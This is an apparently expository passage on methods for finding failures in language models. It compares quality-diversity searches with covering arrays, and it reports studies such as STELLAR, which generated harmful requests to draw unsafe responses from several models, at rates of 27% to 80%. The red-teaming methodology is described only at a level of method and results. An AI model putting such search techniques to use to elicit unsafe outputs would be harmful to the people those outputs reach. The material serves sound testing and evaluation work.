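The discount is a running record of what the search has achieved in that part of the map. In CMA-MAE, each cell has a discount that starts at the lowest possible score. When a reply scores above the discount, the discount moves a fraction α of the way towards that score. With α = 0.1, a reply that scores 0.9 raises a discount of 0 to 0.09, so a later reply that scores 1.0 still counts as an improvement of 0.91. The discount rises with further visits until other cells offer larger improvements and the search moves on. If the discount rose to 0.9 immediately, the reply scoring 1.0 would count as an improvement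 of only 0.1, and the search might leave before finding the worst replies in that cell.

Distortion stalls a search that relies on a histogram of discounts, with one discount per cell. Two solutions in the same cell with the same score get the same improvement, even if one is right beside an unexplored cell. When a whole batch falls into a few cells, the algorithm has little information about which way to move. In a benchmark with ten descriptors and 10,000 cells, CMA-MAE's 540 new solutions per round eventually landed in only about 30 different cells.

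Discount Model Search replaces the histogram with a small neural network that takes a solution's descriptor values and returns a discount. The discount changes smoothly across the map, so a solution slightly closer to unexplored territory gets a slightly lower discount and a larger improvement. After every round, the program trains the network on the latest results. It also trains the network to return the lowest score at the centres of some empty cells, because without this training it gave arbitrary, high discounts in places the search had never visited.

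Tjanaka and colleagues compared five algorithms on the "sphere" benchmark. Each solution is a list of 100 numbers, a simple formula gives the score, and the descriptors are designed to push most solutions towards the middle of the map. Density Descent Search does not use scores and searches towards the least-visited regions. The "line" version of MAP-Elites changes a solution partly along the line between it and another solution in the archive. The table shows average coverage over 20 runs, with 10,000 cells in every map.

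| Algorithm | 2 descriptors | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount Model Search | 95.9% | 89.2% | 96.0% | 87.0% |
| CMA-MAE | 81.0% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 24.2% |
| Density Descent Search | 70.8% | 60.1% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 60.4% | 29.2% | 65.9% | 55.8% |
| MAP-Elites | 50.8% | 2.4% | 35.6% | 40.9% |

The smooth discount clearly helps, since Discount Model Search and CMA-MAE differ mainly in how they represent the discount. But the columns are hard to compare. Ordinary MAP-Elites covered 2% of the map with ten descriptors and 41% with fifty. Adding forty descriptors is very unlikely to have made the space easier to explore, so the percentages probably measure different things.

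This is also a toy problem on which trials take almost no computation. The algorithms ran for 10,000 rounds of 540 solutions each, or 5.4 million evaluations, which is 360 times the number of queries Munshi and colleagues used on each of their main models. The method also changes solutions by adding small amounts to a list of numbers, so to use it on a language model, a tester would first need a way to turn text prompts into numbers and back. The time spent training the network would matter less, because Discount Model Search took about as long as CMA-MAE on image tasks where each solution was slow to evaluate.

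### Using a dataset as the map

Tjanaka and colleagues also let a dataset define the cells. Each item in the dataset becomes a centre, and a solution goes in the cell of the item it most resembles. A shop could use 5,000 past messages this way without anyone naming a descriptor.

Their own items were images, and every pixel value was a descriptor. One task was to arrange triangles to resemble each of 1,000 handwritten digits, with 784 descriptors. All four algorithms that could run on it filled more than 98% of the cells. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, Discount Model Search filled 72% and CMA-MAE 64%. Tjanaka and colleagues think the digits were easy because they look so alike that a small change to the triangles is enough to fill another cell.

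The hardest task used 10,000 landscape photographs and 196,608 descriptors. An image generator produced faces of hikers, and a model that compares image content matched each face to the landscape that suited it best. Discount Model Search filled 377 cells (3.77%), and CMA-MAE filled 1.56%. The two versions of MAP-Elites filled 5% and 7%, but with images far outside the range that the generator had learned to produce, and their QD scores were heavily negative. The number of cells stayed fixed in all these tasks, yet coverage ranged from under 4% to nearly 100%, depending mostly on how varied the dataset was and what the generator could make.

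### Archives without a grid

Some algorithms have no cells. The simplest kind keeps a new solution if it is at least a set distance from everything in the archive, or if it is better than the solutions nearby. Janmohamed and Cully (2025), in *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*, explain why that distance is hard to choose. If it is too large, the archive accepts hardly anything new, and if it is too small, poor solutions survive because they never compete.

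Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, remove the need for a set distance. Their algorithm keeps a population of fixed size N and ranks each solution i by how far it is from better ones:

rank score of i = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Here d₁ to d_k are the distances in descriptor space from solution i to the k nearest solutions with a higher quality score. A solution with the highest quality score gets an infinite rank score, so it always survives. After each round, the program keeps the N solutions with the highest rank scores.

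Suppose the shop receives three messages, described by politeness and length, and k = 1. Message A, at (0.2, 0.2), drew a reply that scored 0.9 for wrongness. Message B, at (0.3, 0.2), scored 0.7, and message C, at (0.9, 0.8), scored 0.3. No message scored higher than A, so A's rank score is infinite. B's rank score is 0.1, its distance from A, and C's is 0.85, its distance from B, the nearest message that scored higher. If there is room for only two, the program keeps A and C. It drops B, even though B drew a worse reply than C, because A is a similar message that drew an even worse reply.

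Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot in a maze, using positions along its path as descriptors and increasing the number of positions. Thirty positions give 60 dimensions. Over ten runs at each setting, Dominated Novelty Search had significantly higher coverage and QD scores than MAP-Elites with fixed cells at every setting. It also beat two other algorithms without fixed cells, though the differences were not significant with two and ten positions. Their explanation is that as positions are added, more of the map's cells represent paths that no robot could follow, and the remaining cells hold too few solutions to build on. On a task with two descriptors and no obstacles, where the cells matched the space well, MAP-Elites did about as well as Dominated Novelty Search.

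To report coverage, however, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues had to sort each population into a separate set of cells with random centres. A tester who wants a coverage figure therefore still has to divide up the space. The size of the archive is a poor substitute for this figure. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which searches for varied recommendations, a language model decided whether each new entry was novel. The archive kept growing, but the average difference in meaning between its entries changed little after about 100 evaluations, probably because the new entries differed from their neighbours but fell within the range that the archive already spanned.

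### Learned descriptors

All the methods so far need someone to choose the descriptors or supply a dataset. AURORA, an algorithm from *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021), learns the descriptors during the search. It first runs some robots and records raw data, such as a colour picture of the scene made up of 12,288 numbers. It then trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the data into a few numbers (ten by default) and tries to rebuild the original from them. AURORA uses those few numbers as the descriptors.

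The search continues with an archive that has no grid. After 10, 30, 60 and 100 rounds, and then at growing intervals, the program retrains the autoencoder on everything in the archive and recalculates all the descriptors. It also raises the minimum distance between solutions when the archive is larger than a target size and lowers it when the archive is smaller.

On three simulated tasks, AURORA covered the robots' possible final positions nearly as well as an algorithm that used final position as its descriptor. It also found variety that the other algorithm missed. With more than two learned descriptors, it found more ways for a six-legged robot to tilt, and in some runs the robot rolled onto its back. In an air-hockey task, it found more varied paths by which a puck could reach the same spot, though the quality of the solutions at each spot was lower.

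For language models, a learned descriptor might pick up a property of conversations that no tester thought to list. It could also merge descriptors that vary together, so that ten measurements become two or three. But the autoencoder keeps whatever helps it rebuild the data, which may have little to do with failures. For the shop, one word can decide whether a return is allowed, yet two messages that differ only in that word would probably have almost identical descriptors.

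The same concern applies to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a ready-made network assigns to texts or images so that similar items get similar lists. In *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) built archives for games and wrestling soft robots from video embeddings with 2,560 dimensions. They avoided fixed cells because nobody could predict how much of the space the videos would occupy, and so how many cells would be needed. Instead, their archive moves its centres as it grows. A new centre replaces one of the two closest existing centres if it is farther from every existing centre than those two are from each other.

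### Reading a learned map and comparing two models

If a model fails in the cell "rude and long", the shop knows which kind of message the model handles badly, but if it fails where the third learned descriptor is above 0.8, someone has to read the messages there and guess what they share. What they share may be hard to describe briefly. In Grillotti and Cully's maze task, some robots that finished almost side by side were far apart on the learned map, although the pictures used to train the autoencoder contained the same information as the positions. When the researchers trained a new autoencoder from scratch on the same archive, the map became more orderly even though the robots' behaviour had not changed. The first map's strange shape therefore came from the order in which the first autoencoder had been trained on the data.

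This makes it difficult to compare two models. If each model's search learns its own descriptors, a region on one map has no counterpart on the other, so nobody can tell whether the second model fails in the same place. *Loreley* (2026), a system that evolves whole software projects, illustrates the problem. It computes its axes from the code by finding the directions along which the data vary most. Its archives reached between 14% and 17% coverage, but their axes and numbers of cells differed, so the percentages do not show which search explored more. The experiment also did not check whether programs in different cells behave differently when they run.

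A tester can avoid some of this by learning the descriptors once from a shared pool of messages and then freezing them, so that both models get the same map. For response descriptors, the pool should include replies from both models, since descriptors learned from one model's replies may miss something only the other model does.

### Evidence from language models

All the results above except those in *QD-Rec* come from simulated robots, games, images, program code and mathematical benchmarks. Mitra and the other red-teaming studies with small grids did not use Voronoi cells, Discount Model Search, Dominated Novelty Search or AURORA, and neither did *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*.

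Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran the closest test in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, using Voronoi cells to collect varied outputs from language models. In their main experiment, they asked Llama-3-70B to solve programming problems in many different ways. Two descriptors came from an embedding of the generated program, which they compressed from 768 numbers to two with a method they fitted once and then froze. The other six were the program's length, its complexity and four yes-or-no values for its style, such as whether it uses recursion. The map therefore had eight dimensions and 1,024 cells.

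With 500 evaluations per run, their method reached an average coverage of 41% over 30 runs, compared with 28% for an earlier method that uses a language model's feedback to judge variety and 18% for ordinary MAP-Elites. Coverage was 34% with only the embedding and 31% with only the handwritten features, so the two kinds of descriptor seem to complement each other. The variety also helped somewhat in testing. Programs from the archive exposed an average of 4.2 unusual cases per function, such as empty inputs, compared with 3.1 for the earlier method.

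The scores are harder to interpret. A program scores 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, so the QD score should equal the number of cells that hold a working program. Guo and colleagues report a QD score of 26 with about 420 cells filled. Either about 94% of the stored programs did not work, or they scaled one of the two figures without explaining how.

Guo and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the space formed by two sets of descriptors together. This number is at least the product of the numbers for each set alone, divided by a factor that depends on how much information the sets share. They present this as a benefit, because independent descriptors capture more variety, but it also means a tester has more to cover. If one set needs 100 balls and an unrelated set needs 100, the two together need at least 10,000. They measured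 the overlap between their embedding and their handwritten features and found it small, so a fixed map could gain little from redundancy in their case.

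## Can testing small combinations replace testing all of them?

Combinatorial interaction testing can handle descriptors that vary independently. It keeps all of them but does not try to fill every cell. The tester gives each descriptor a finite list of values, which makes it a factor, and runs enough tests to include every pair of values from different factors, or every set of three or four, at least once. If failures depend on only a few factors at a time, these tests will trigger them all, however many factors there are.

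The tester has to set the factors before the model answers, so the method works with properties of the prompt but not of the response. It also produces a list of passes and failures instead of a map with the worst response in each cell.

### Every pair in four tests

Suppose the shop's tester tracks three factors with two values each: tone, length, and whether the customer has a receipt. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of message, but four tests contain every pair of values:

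| Test | Tone | Length | Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polite | short | yes |
| 2 | polite | long | no |
| 3 | rude | short | no |
| 4 | rude | long | yes |

To build this list, the tester first writes down the four combinations of tone and length, which require one test each. Suppose test 1, which is polite and short, has a receipt. Test 2 is also polite, so it must have no receipt, because polite messages have to appear both with and without one. Test 3 is also short, so it must have none for the same reason. Test 4 needs a receipt so that rude messages and long messages also appear both ways.

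Each test contains three pairs of values, so the four tests contain 12, which is exactly the number of possible pairs. The list is a covering array for 2-way combinations, where a t-way combination is a particular choice of values for t of the factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) uses the same array for a device with three switches.

The four tests cover only half of the 3-way combinations. If the shop's model gives a wrong answer only to rude, long messages from customers without a receipt, all four will pass.

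### How many tests an array needs

With k factors of v values each, there are C(k,t) ways to choose t factors and v^t ways to set their values:

number of t-way combinations = C(k,t) × v^t

Here C(k,t) = k! / (t! × (k − t)!). A single test contains C(k,t) of these combinations, one for each choice of t factors, so v^t tests would be enough if they never repeated a combination. No array can be smaller, because any t factors have v^t combinations of values and each test contains only one of them. Most arrays are larger because some repetition is unavoidable.

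Take 20 factors with five values each. The full grid has 5^20 cells, or about 9.5 × 10^13, and 15,000 queries would reach one cell in six billion. For small combinations, even random tests do much better. A random test contains a particular t-way combination with probability 1/v^t, so N random tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N. By the union bound, the chance that at least one combination is missing is no more than the sum of the chances for each one:

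chance of a gap ≤ C(k,t) × v^t × (1 − 1/v^t)^N

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for N gives the number of random tests that contain every combination with at least 95% probability:

N = ln(C(k,t) × v^t / 0.05) / −ln(1 − 1/v^t)

There are C(20,2) = 190 pairs of factors and 190 × 25 = 4,750 combinations of their values, so N = ln(95,000) / 0.0408 = 281. The table gives the results for larger combinations. Its last two columns show the sizes of arrays that Kuhn, Kacker and Lei built with ACTS, a free program from NIST, for 20 factors with four and six values each. The size for five values should fall in between.

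| t | Combinations | Lower limit (5^t) | Random tests | Built array, 4 values | Built array, 6 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 25 | 281 | 37 | 86 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 125 | 1,850 | 209 | 757 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 625 | 11,200 | 1,126 | 6,291 |
| 6 | 605,625,000 | 15,625 | 363,000 | not given | not given |

*Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) gives a bound which guarantees that an array of about 181,000 tests exists for 6-way combinations. With 15,000 queries, a tester could cover all 4-way combinations of 20 factors, even with random tests, but not all 6-way combinations. The same budget would be too small for a full grid of six factors.

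The number of tests grows slowly with the number of factors, which appears only inside a logarithm in the formula for N. The 4-way arrays for six-valued factors in NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* have 6,015 tests for 20 factors, 8,550 for 40, 11,203 for 80 and 13,908 for 160. Each doubling of the number of factors adds about 2,500 to 2,700 tests but squares the number of cells in the full grid.

The number of tests grows quickly with the size of the combinations and the number of values per factor, but slowly with the number of factors. It is roughly proportional to v^t × log k, where v is the number of values per factor, t is the number of factors in each combination, and k is the total number of factors. Going from 4-way to 5-way combinations therefore multiplies the number of tests by about v. NIST advises testers to keep each factor below about ten values but sees no problem with hundreds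 of factors, and has built test sets for more than 2,000. Munshi and colleagues' grid had the opposite shape, with only two descriptors but 25 levels on each.

### Building an array one factor at a time

ACTS uses a family of methods that add one factor at a time. Suppose the shop's tester adds a fourth factor to the four tests above, whether this is the customer's first contact or a repeat. The program gives each test whichever value adds more new pairs:

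1. Test 1 gets "first". Either value would add three new pairs.
2. Test 2 gets "repeat", which adds three new pairs. "First" would add two.
3. Test 3 gets "repeat". Either value would add two.
4. Test 4 gets "first", which adds two. "Repeat" would add one.
5. Two pairs are still missing: a first contact without a receipt, and a repeat contact with one. No message can contain both, so the program adds two more tests.

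The result is six tests for 16 kinds of message, but five would have been enough. If test 4 had used "repeat", three pairs would have remained untested, and a single rude, long message from a first-time contact without a receipt would have covered all three. The program misses this because it is greedy, meaning it always takes the largest immediate gain.

For pairs of two-valued factors, a formula gives the exact minimum number of tests, and ten tests are enough for 126 factors. For most other arrays, Sarkar and Colbourn explain, the minimum is unknown. Another greedy method, AETG, adds one whole test at a time, aiming to cover as many missing combinations as possible. Finding the best next test is too hard for large problems, so AETG uses a good one.

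The last few combinations take the most work to cover. For 6-way combinations of 16 three-valued factors, Sarkar and Colbourn found that the first 1,000 random tests covered about as many combinations as 1,000 carefully chosen ones, and that careful selection covered more only later. They start with random tests, then add tests for the combinations those missed. With 54 three-valued factors, a purely random method needs 17,236 tests, while starting with 12,402 random tests and adding one for each missing combination takes at most 13,162. This two-stage method also saves memory because the program no longer has to track all 18.8 billion combinations.

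Accepting a few gaps in coverage reduces the number of tests even further. *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (Kuhn, 2016) gives an example with 30 yes-or-no factors, where 33 tests cover every 3-way combination and 18 cover about 95% of them.

If a test in the array describes a message that nobody could write, the tester can't just delete it, because it may be the only test that contains some possible pairs. Mercan and Yilmaz (2016), in *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, handle this with a constraint solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The tester writes rules for what is possible, and the solver removes every combination that breaks them. Their method then takes the remaining combinations one by one, adding each to an existing test if the solver finds them compatible and starting a new test if not.

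The solver can find conflicts that arise only when rules are combined. Suppose that customers who have bought nothing cannot have an order number, and that the shop's form requires an order number to report a fault. Together, these rules mean that someone who has bought nothing cannot report a fault. But the solver can use only the rules that the tester has written down.

### How many factors a software failure needs

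A 4-way array is useful only to the extent that failures need at most four factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, checked this for ordinary software. They read 329 error reports from a large scientific data system that NASA was developing and counted how many conditions each failure required. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

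They compared the results with earlier studies of recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later added network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance program. The table shows the share of failures triggered by at most one, two or three factors.

| System | One | Up to two | Up to three | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
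| Mozilla browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Apache server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 5 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 5 |

Researchers planted the faults in the collision-avoidance program, while the others arose naturally. NIST's name for the pattern is the interaction rule, which says that most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three, four or more. By 2016, Kuhn had ten collections of failures, including some from the MySQL database and a second set from Apache, and no failure in any of them took more than six factors to trigger. Among 3,045 reported vulnerabilities that let an attacker make a service unavailable, 93% took one factor to trigger and none took more than three.

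Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that the pattern comes from the way people write programs. In aircraft software, they counted the variables in 7,685 conditions that decide which branch of the code runs next. About 74% of these conditions used one variable and 98% used at most three. But one used 19, so a program could have a failure that needs far more than six factors. A language model's answers do not come from handwritten conditions like these, so its failures may not follow the same pattern.

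### From past failures to a rule for testing

If no failure needs more than t factors, a t-way array will trigger every failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo acknowledge that nobody can know t in advance, so they propose estimating it from the history of similar systems and adding a margin. For example, if a type of application has never had a failure that needed more than four factors, its testers might cover all 5-way combinations.

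That history includes only failures that someone noticed and explained. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software, only 109 had enough detail for the researchers to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight particular values, each out of five possible values, would occur in one random message in 390,625, and an engineer who saw it might never identify all eight. Complex failures are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data. Some of the counts may also be too high. Some browser and server reports did not make clear which conditions mattered, and the researchers counted the doubtful ones, so the failures listed as needing six factors may have needed fewer.

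The data could also depend on when the failures were found. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suspect that testing and use remove the simple failures first and leave the complex ones. But the medical devices were already on the market, and their failures were simpler than those of the browser and server, which were still in development.

An experiment with exhaustive tests avoids the problem of missing reports. NIST had written 36,626 tests, covering every combination of a chosen set of values, for a standard that governs how web pages respond to events such as clicks and key presses. Kuhn reports that a 4-way array of 1,818 tests found all 72 failures that the full set had found. The 2-way and 3-way arrays found only 27, so a tester who stopped at three factors would have missed more than half. However, Kuhn's results list a pass or a failure for only 509 of the 1,818 tests, and the outcome of the rest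 is unclear.

Even an exhaustive test set covers only the factors and values that people chose. Kuhn describes a search-and-replace function that failed when the search text and the replacement were both one character long. This counts as a 2-way failure if "one character" is on the list of lengths. If the tester had listed only "short" and "long", a 2-way array might have used five-character texts for "short" and missed the failure.

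The number of factors needed to trigger a failure also depends on how the tester defines them. A failure triggered by angry messages involves one factor if the shop's tester treats anger as a single factor, but may involve three if the tester tracks capital letters, insults and threats separately. A maximum of six therefore partly reflects how engineers describe their systems.

One fault can also mask another. Suppose the shop's model refuses to answer any message that contains an insult. Tests with insults cannot show whether the model misstates the returns policy, even though their combinations count as covered. In a small array, many pairs appear in only one test, so a single refusal can leave a pair effectively untested.

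Most of the software in these studies would also give the same result every time, unlike a language model. If a combination makes the model fail 10% of the time, a single test will miss the failure 90% of the time. Covering larger combinations helps. With five values per factor, a 4-way array contains every pair at least 25 times, because each pair must appear with all 25 combinations of any two other factors. If a pair causes failures 10% of the time, 25 tests have a 93% chance of catching at least one failure, but a particular 4-way combination may still appear only once.

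Randomness also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. A failed test with 20 factors contains 190 pairs and 4,845 four-way combinations. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei narrow these down by ruling out every combination that also appears in a passing test. A language model may pass a test by chance, so this method can rule out the real cause.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo set two further conditions for treating such tests as equivalent to exhaustive ones: the factors must have few distinct values, and the software's behaviour must not depend on complex sequences of events. Long conversations break the second condition unless the tests also cover the order of messages. NIST still describes the approach as "effectively exhaustive", but adds on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that there is "no guarantee of finding all defects". An array guarantees only that certain combinations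 appeared in the tests. Concluding that no failures remain depends on the interaction rule and the choice of factors.

### Covering arrays compared with random tests

Random tests are much easier to produce than covering arrays and contain most small combinations. For 20 factors with six values each, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei found that 86 random tests contained 91% of all pairs, while their array of the same size contained 100%. For 4-way combinations, 6,291 random tests contained 99.2%. But across 20 configurations of factors and values, random sets had to be on average 3.9 times as large as the array to contain every pair, and 3.2 times as large to contain every 4-way combination.

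More complete coverage does not always reveal more failures. Kuhn describes a test of a network simulator with 14 factors and about 31 million possible configurations. Some configurations caused a deadlock, where parts of the network wait for each other forever. The researchers ran each set of tests at five traffic levels. The table shows the range of results, with averages for the random tests.

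| Combinations covered | Tests | Deadlocks found by array | Deadlocks found by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 28 | 0 | 0.25–0.75 |
| 3-way | 161 | 2–3 | 3 |
| 4-way | 752 | 14 | 10.1–13.3 |

The array did better only with 4-way combinations. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest this is because an array that packs all pairs into few tests may contain fewer larger combinations than random tests do. In one of their examples, a 2-way array contained 43% of all 4-way combinations, compared with 50% for the same number of random tests. The random tests are then more likely to trigger a failure that depends on four factors.

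*Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* (2015) reports a similar pattern. Covering arrays did 10% to 30% better than the random methods when t matched the number of factors needed to trigger a failure. The difference was much smaller when fewer factors were needed, and the arrays were not necessarily better when more were needed. Their advantage over random tests therefore depends on a good guess at t.

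Arrays did much better against hand-designed tests. Kuhn reports that students at the University of Texas at Dallas used 296 array-based tests on four packages of a subway control system and found 22 bugs. The company's own 438 tests had found seven. The students' tests missed one of those seven, so the arrays did not fully replace the company's tests.

A small gap in coverage matters more when a system has many faults. If random tests contain 99% of the 4-way combinations, they have a 99% chance of triggering a failure that depends on one such combination. With 50 independent failures, the chance of triggering them all is 0.99^50, or about 61%. For large problems, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest generating random tests, measuring which combinations they contain and adding tests for the missing ones. Someone testing a language model could instead start with existing prompts, such as those in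 a MAP-Elites archive, as long as each prompt is labeled with its value for every factor.

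## Do language model failures depend on only a few factors?

Covering arrays work for ordinary software because most recorded failures depended on only one or two factors, and none depended on more than six, a pattern called the interaction rule. For arrays to work as well on language models, testers must be able to list the factors that matter, most failures must depend on only a few of them, and a failure must recur when the same combination appears in a different message.

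None of this is certain. The shop's tester can list tone, length and whether the customer has a receipt, but no finite list covers every way to word a complaint. The model might give a wrong answer only when six details coincide. It may also choose its words partly at random, so it can answer the same message wrongly once and correctly the next time.

### Early trials on images and synonyms

*TestifAI* (2026) points out that research on deep learning has mostly used arrays to produce varied inputs, not to study how combinations affect behaviour. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues did look for a link between combinations and errors. They trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has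 a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and its region on a map learned by an autoencoder.

At a rotation of 45 degrees, the classifier recognised 49% of the images whose pairs of values had all appeared in training, but 18% of those with a new pair. The choice of factors mattered, because coverage had no relation to accuracy without the learned map. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, tried learning better factors for six datasets. They measured the share of combinations in the training data that were missing from the test data, separately for the cases a classifier got right and those it got wrong. A wider gap between the two shares means that coverage predicts errors better. The best of three learning methods widened the gap in 10 of 18 comparisons and narrowed it in three, all on a dataset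 of rice grains. Both studies compare the combinations in training data with those in test data, so they don't show how many factors it takes to cause an error.

In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023), Garn, Kampel and Leithner tested language models by replacing words in yes-or-no questions with synonyms. They used 2-way arrays, so every combination of synonyms for any two words appeared in at least one version of the question. The correct answer should stay the same across versions, so the tester needs no new answer key. *KomMKonLLM*, a dataset from 2025, contains results of the same procedure for 27 questions and six newer models. Because these tests covered only pairs, they can't show whether larger combinations would expose more failures.

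### A covering array against an evolutionary search

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-way array with random tests and an evolutionary search. In all three methods, each test starts as a list of feature values, and a language model writes a message that matches the list. The search, also called STELLAR, works on 20 lists at a time. It swaps values between lists, changes some values at random and keeps the lists that draw the worst responses. It has no cells to fill, unlike MAP-Elites.

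The safety test sent harmful requests to six models. Eight features described the kind of harm, the style of the request (such as politeness, slang and persuasion) and disturbances such as typing errors and missing words. The navigation test asked two in-car assistants to find places such as restaurants. It had 13 features, including price, cuisine, parking and how indirectly the driver asks, with 11,664,000 possible combinations. One assistant used a public database and ran on three models, and the other was an industrial system from BMW.

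Each method had six runs of about 1,000 tests, each lasting two hours for safety and three for navigation. The safety test also included ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through a table of combinations of fewer features.

STELLAR found the most failures on every system, on average 2.5 times as many as the other methods and at most 4.3 times as many. In the safety test, the share of its messages that drew an unsafe response ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B, and was on average 2.2 times that of the best alternative. The 4-way array did about as well as random tests, and ASTRAL beat them both on only two of the six models. In the navigation test, STELLAR's inputs caused failures 24% to 39% of the time.

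The methods differed less in the variety of failures they found. Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods, clustered the failing messages by similarity, and measured the share of clusters that contained failures from each method.

| System and model | STELLAR | ASTRAL | 4-way array | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Safety, Mistral 7B | 82% | 58% | 90% | 92% |
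| Safety, DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 65% | 88% | 89% |
| Safety, Qwen 3-8B | 86% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| Safety, GPT-4o | 93% | 78% | 91% | 93% |
| Safety, GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Navigation, Mistral 7B | 100% | not run | 100% | 100% |
| Navigation, DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | not run | 100% | 100% |
| Navigation, GPT-5-Chat | 96% | not run | 88% | 87% |
| BMW system, GPT-5-Chat | 99% | not run | 95% | 96% |

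On four of the six models in the safety test, the array and random tests covered 5 to 10 percentage points more of the clusters than STELLAR, even though they found fewer failures. An evolutionary search like STELLAR keeps testing near inputs that have already made the model fail, so counting failures favors it over an array, which spreads its tests out by design.

STELLAR's larger count therefore does not mean that failures need more than four factors. If anything, the high failure rates suggest that many failures are easy to trigger, which would also explain why the array had no advantage over random tests. But Sorokin and colleagues did not run 2-way or 3-way arrays, and they did not change the features of failing messages one by one to see which mattered. The time limit may also have prevented some of the array's tests from running, since a 4-way array for 20 four-valued factors needs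 1,126 tests.

### Every combination of two damaged inputs

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested every pairing of a damaged picture with a damaged question, so they could check exactly what a smaller set of tests would have missed. They gave 1,500 questions about pictures to four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They damaged the pictures in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 20 versions of each picture and 20 of each question, which make 400 pairings.

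Qwen2.5-VL passed 540 questions in their original form and in all 40 tests with only one input damaged, but it failed 155 of them (29%) on at least one of the 400 combinations. The newer Qwen3-VL failed 170 out of 658 (26%) in the same way. Testing one change at a time therefore missed many failures. On average, the models failed each affected question on only about seven combinations.

A 2-way array for this grid has four factors (the kind and strength of damage to the picture, and the same for the question) and needs 25 tests. The table shows the share of affected questions that different sets of 25 tests found.

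| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| 2-way arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models failed most | 80% | 80% |

Covering pairs did poorly because many of the failures needed a particular kind and strength of damage to each of the two inputs, which makes them 4-way failures. If a tester combined kind and strength into a single value, such as "blur at strength 1", there would be two factors with 20 values each, and the same failures would be 2-way. This wouldn't make them easier to find, because covering every pair would then take all 400 tests, as many as covering every 4-way combination of the original factors.

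The question is also a factor, because a combination that causes a failure on one question is harmless on most others. The four listed factors also don't cover everything that changed. Each strength altered different letters, so when a model fails a question at strength 2 but passes it at strength 3, the difference may depend on which letters changed.

Small combinations did better in a test of answer order. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues rearranged the four options in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Six arrangements are enough to put any three options in every possible order. On four sets of about 100 questions, these six exposed 78% to 100% of the questions where any of the 23 possible rearrangements changed the model's answer. However, they did not compare these six with six random arrangements.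 The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same arrangement, so order may not have caused all of the changes.

### Interactions between the parts of a prompt

Studies that explain individual outputs give more direct evidence of how many parts of a prompt interact at once. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) blanked out different sets of words or sentences in a prompt and recorded how the output changed. They fitted a formula with a term for each group of words that acts together. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" each look negative but are positive together. The method can handle prompts with about 1,000 parts, but the groups that mattered mostly had fewer than five members.

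Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, needed only about 200 terms to describe the outputs in two tasks. They also found that when they removed one member from a strong group, the remaining group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time on average. If failures behave the same way, a tester who covers only pairs might see scores worsen before finding the larger combination that causes an outright failure.

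But these formulas describe how the output usually varies, and a rare failure has little effect on that. Suppose a failure occurs only when eight particular words are present. If the program blanks out each word half the time, the failure occurs in only one version in 256, and a formula can fit the outputs well without accounting for it.

Interactions among many factors may also be less likely to recur. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that small changes to a prompt's template disturb the effects of large groups most and small groups least. A failure that depends on many details might therefore disappear when a tester rewords the message.

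A factorial experiment, which runs every combination of a few factors, can measure interactions between whole properties of a prompt. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, or 27 conditions. It defines the interaction as:

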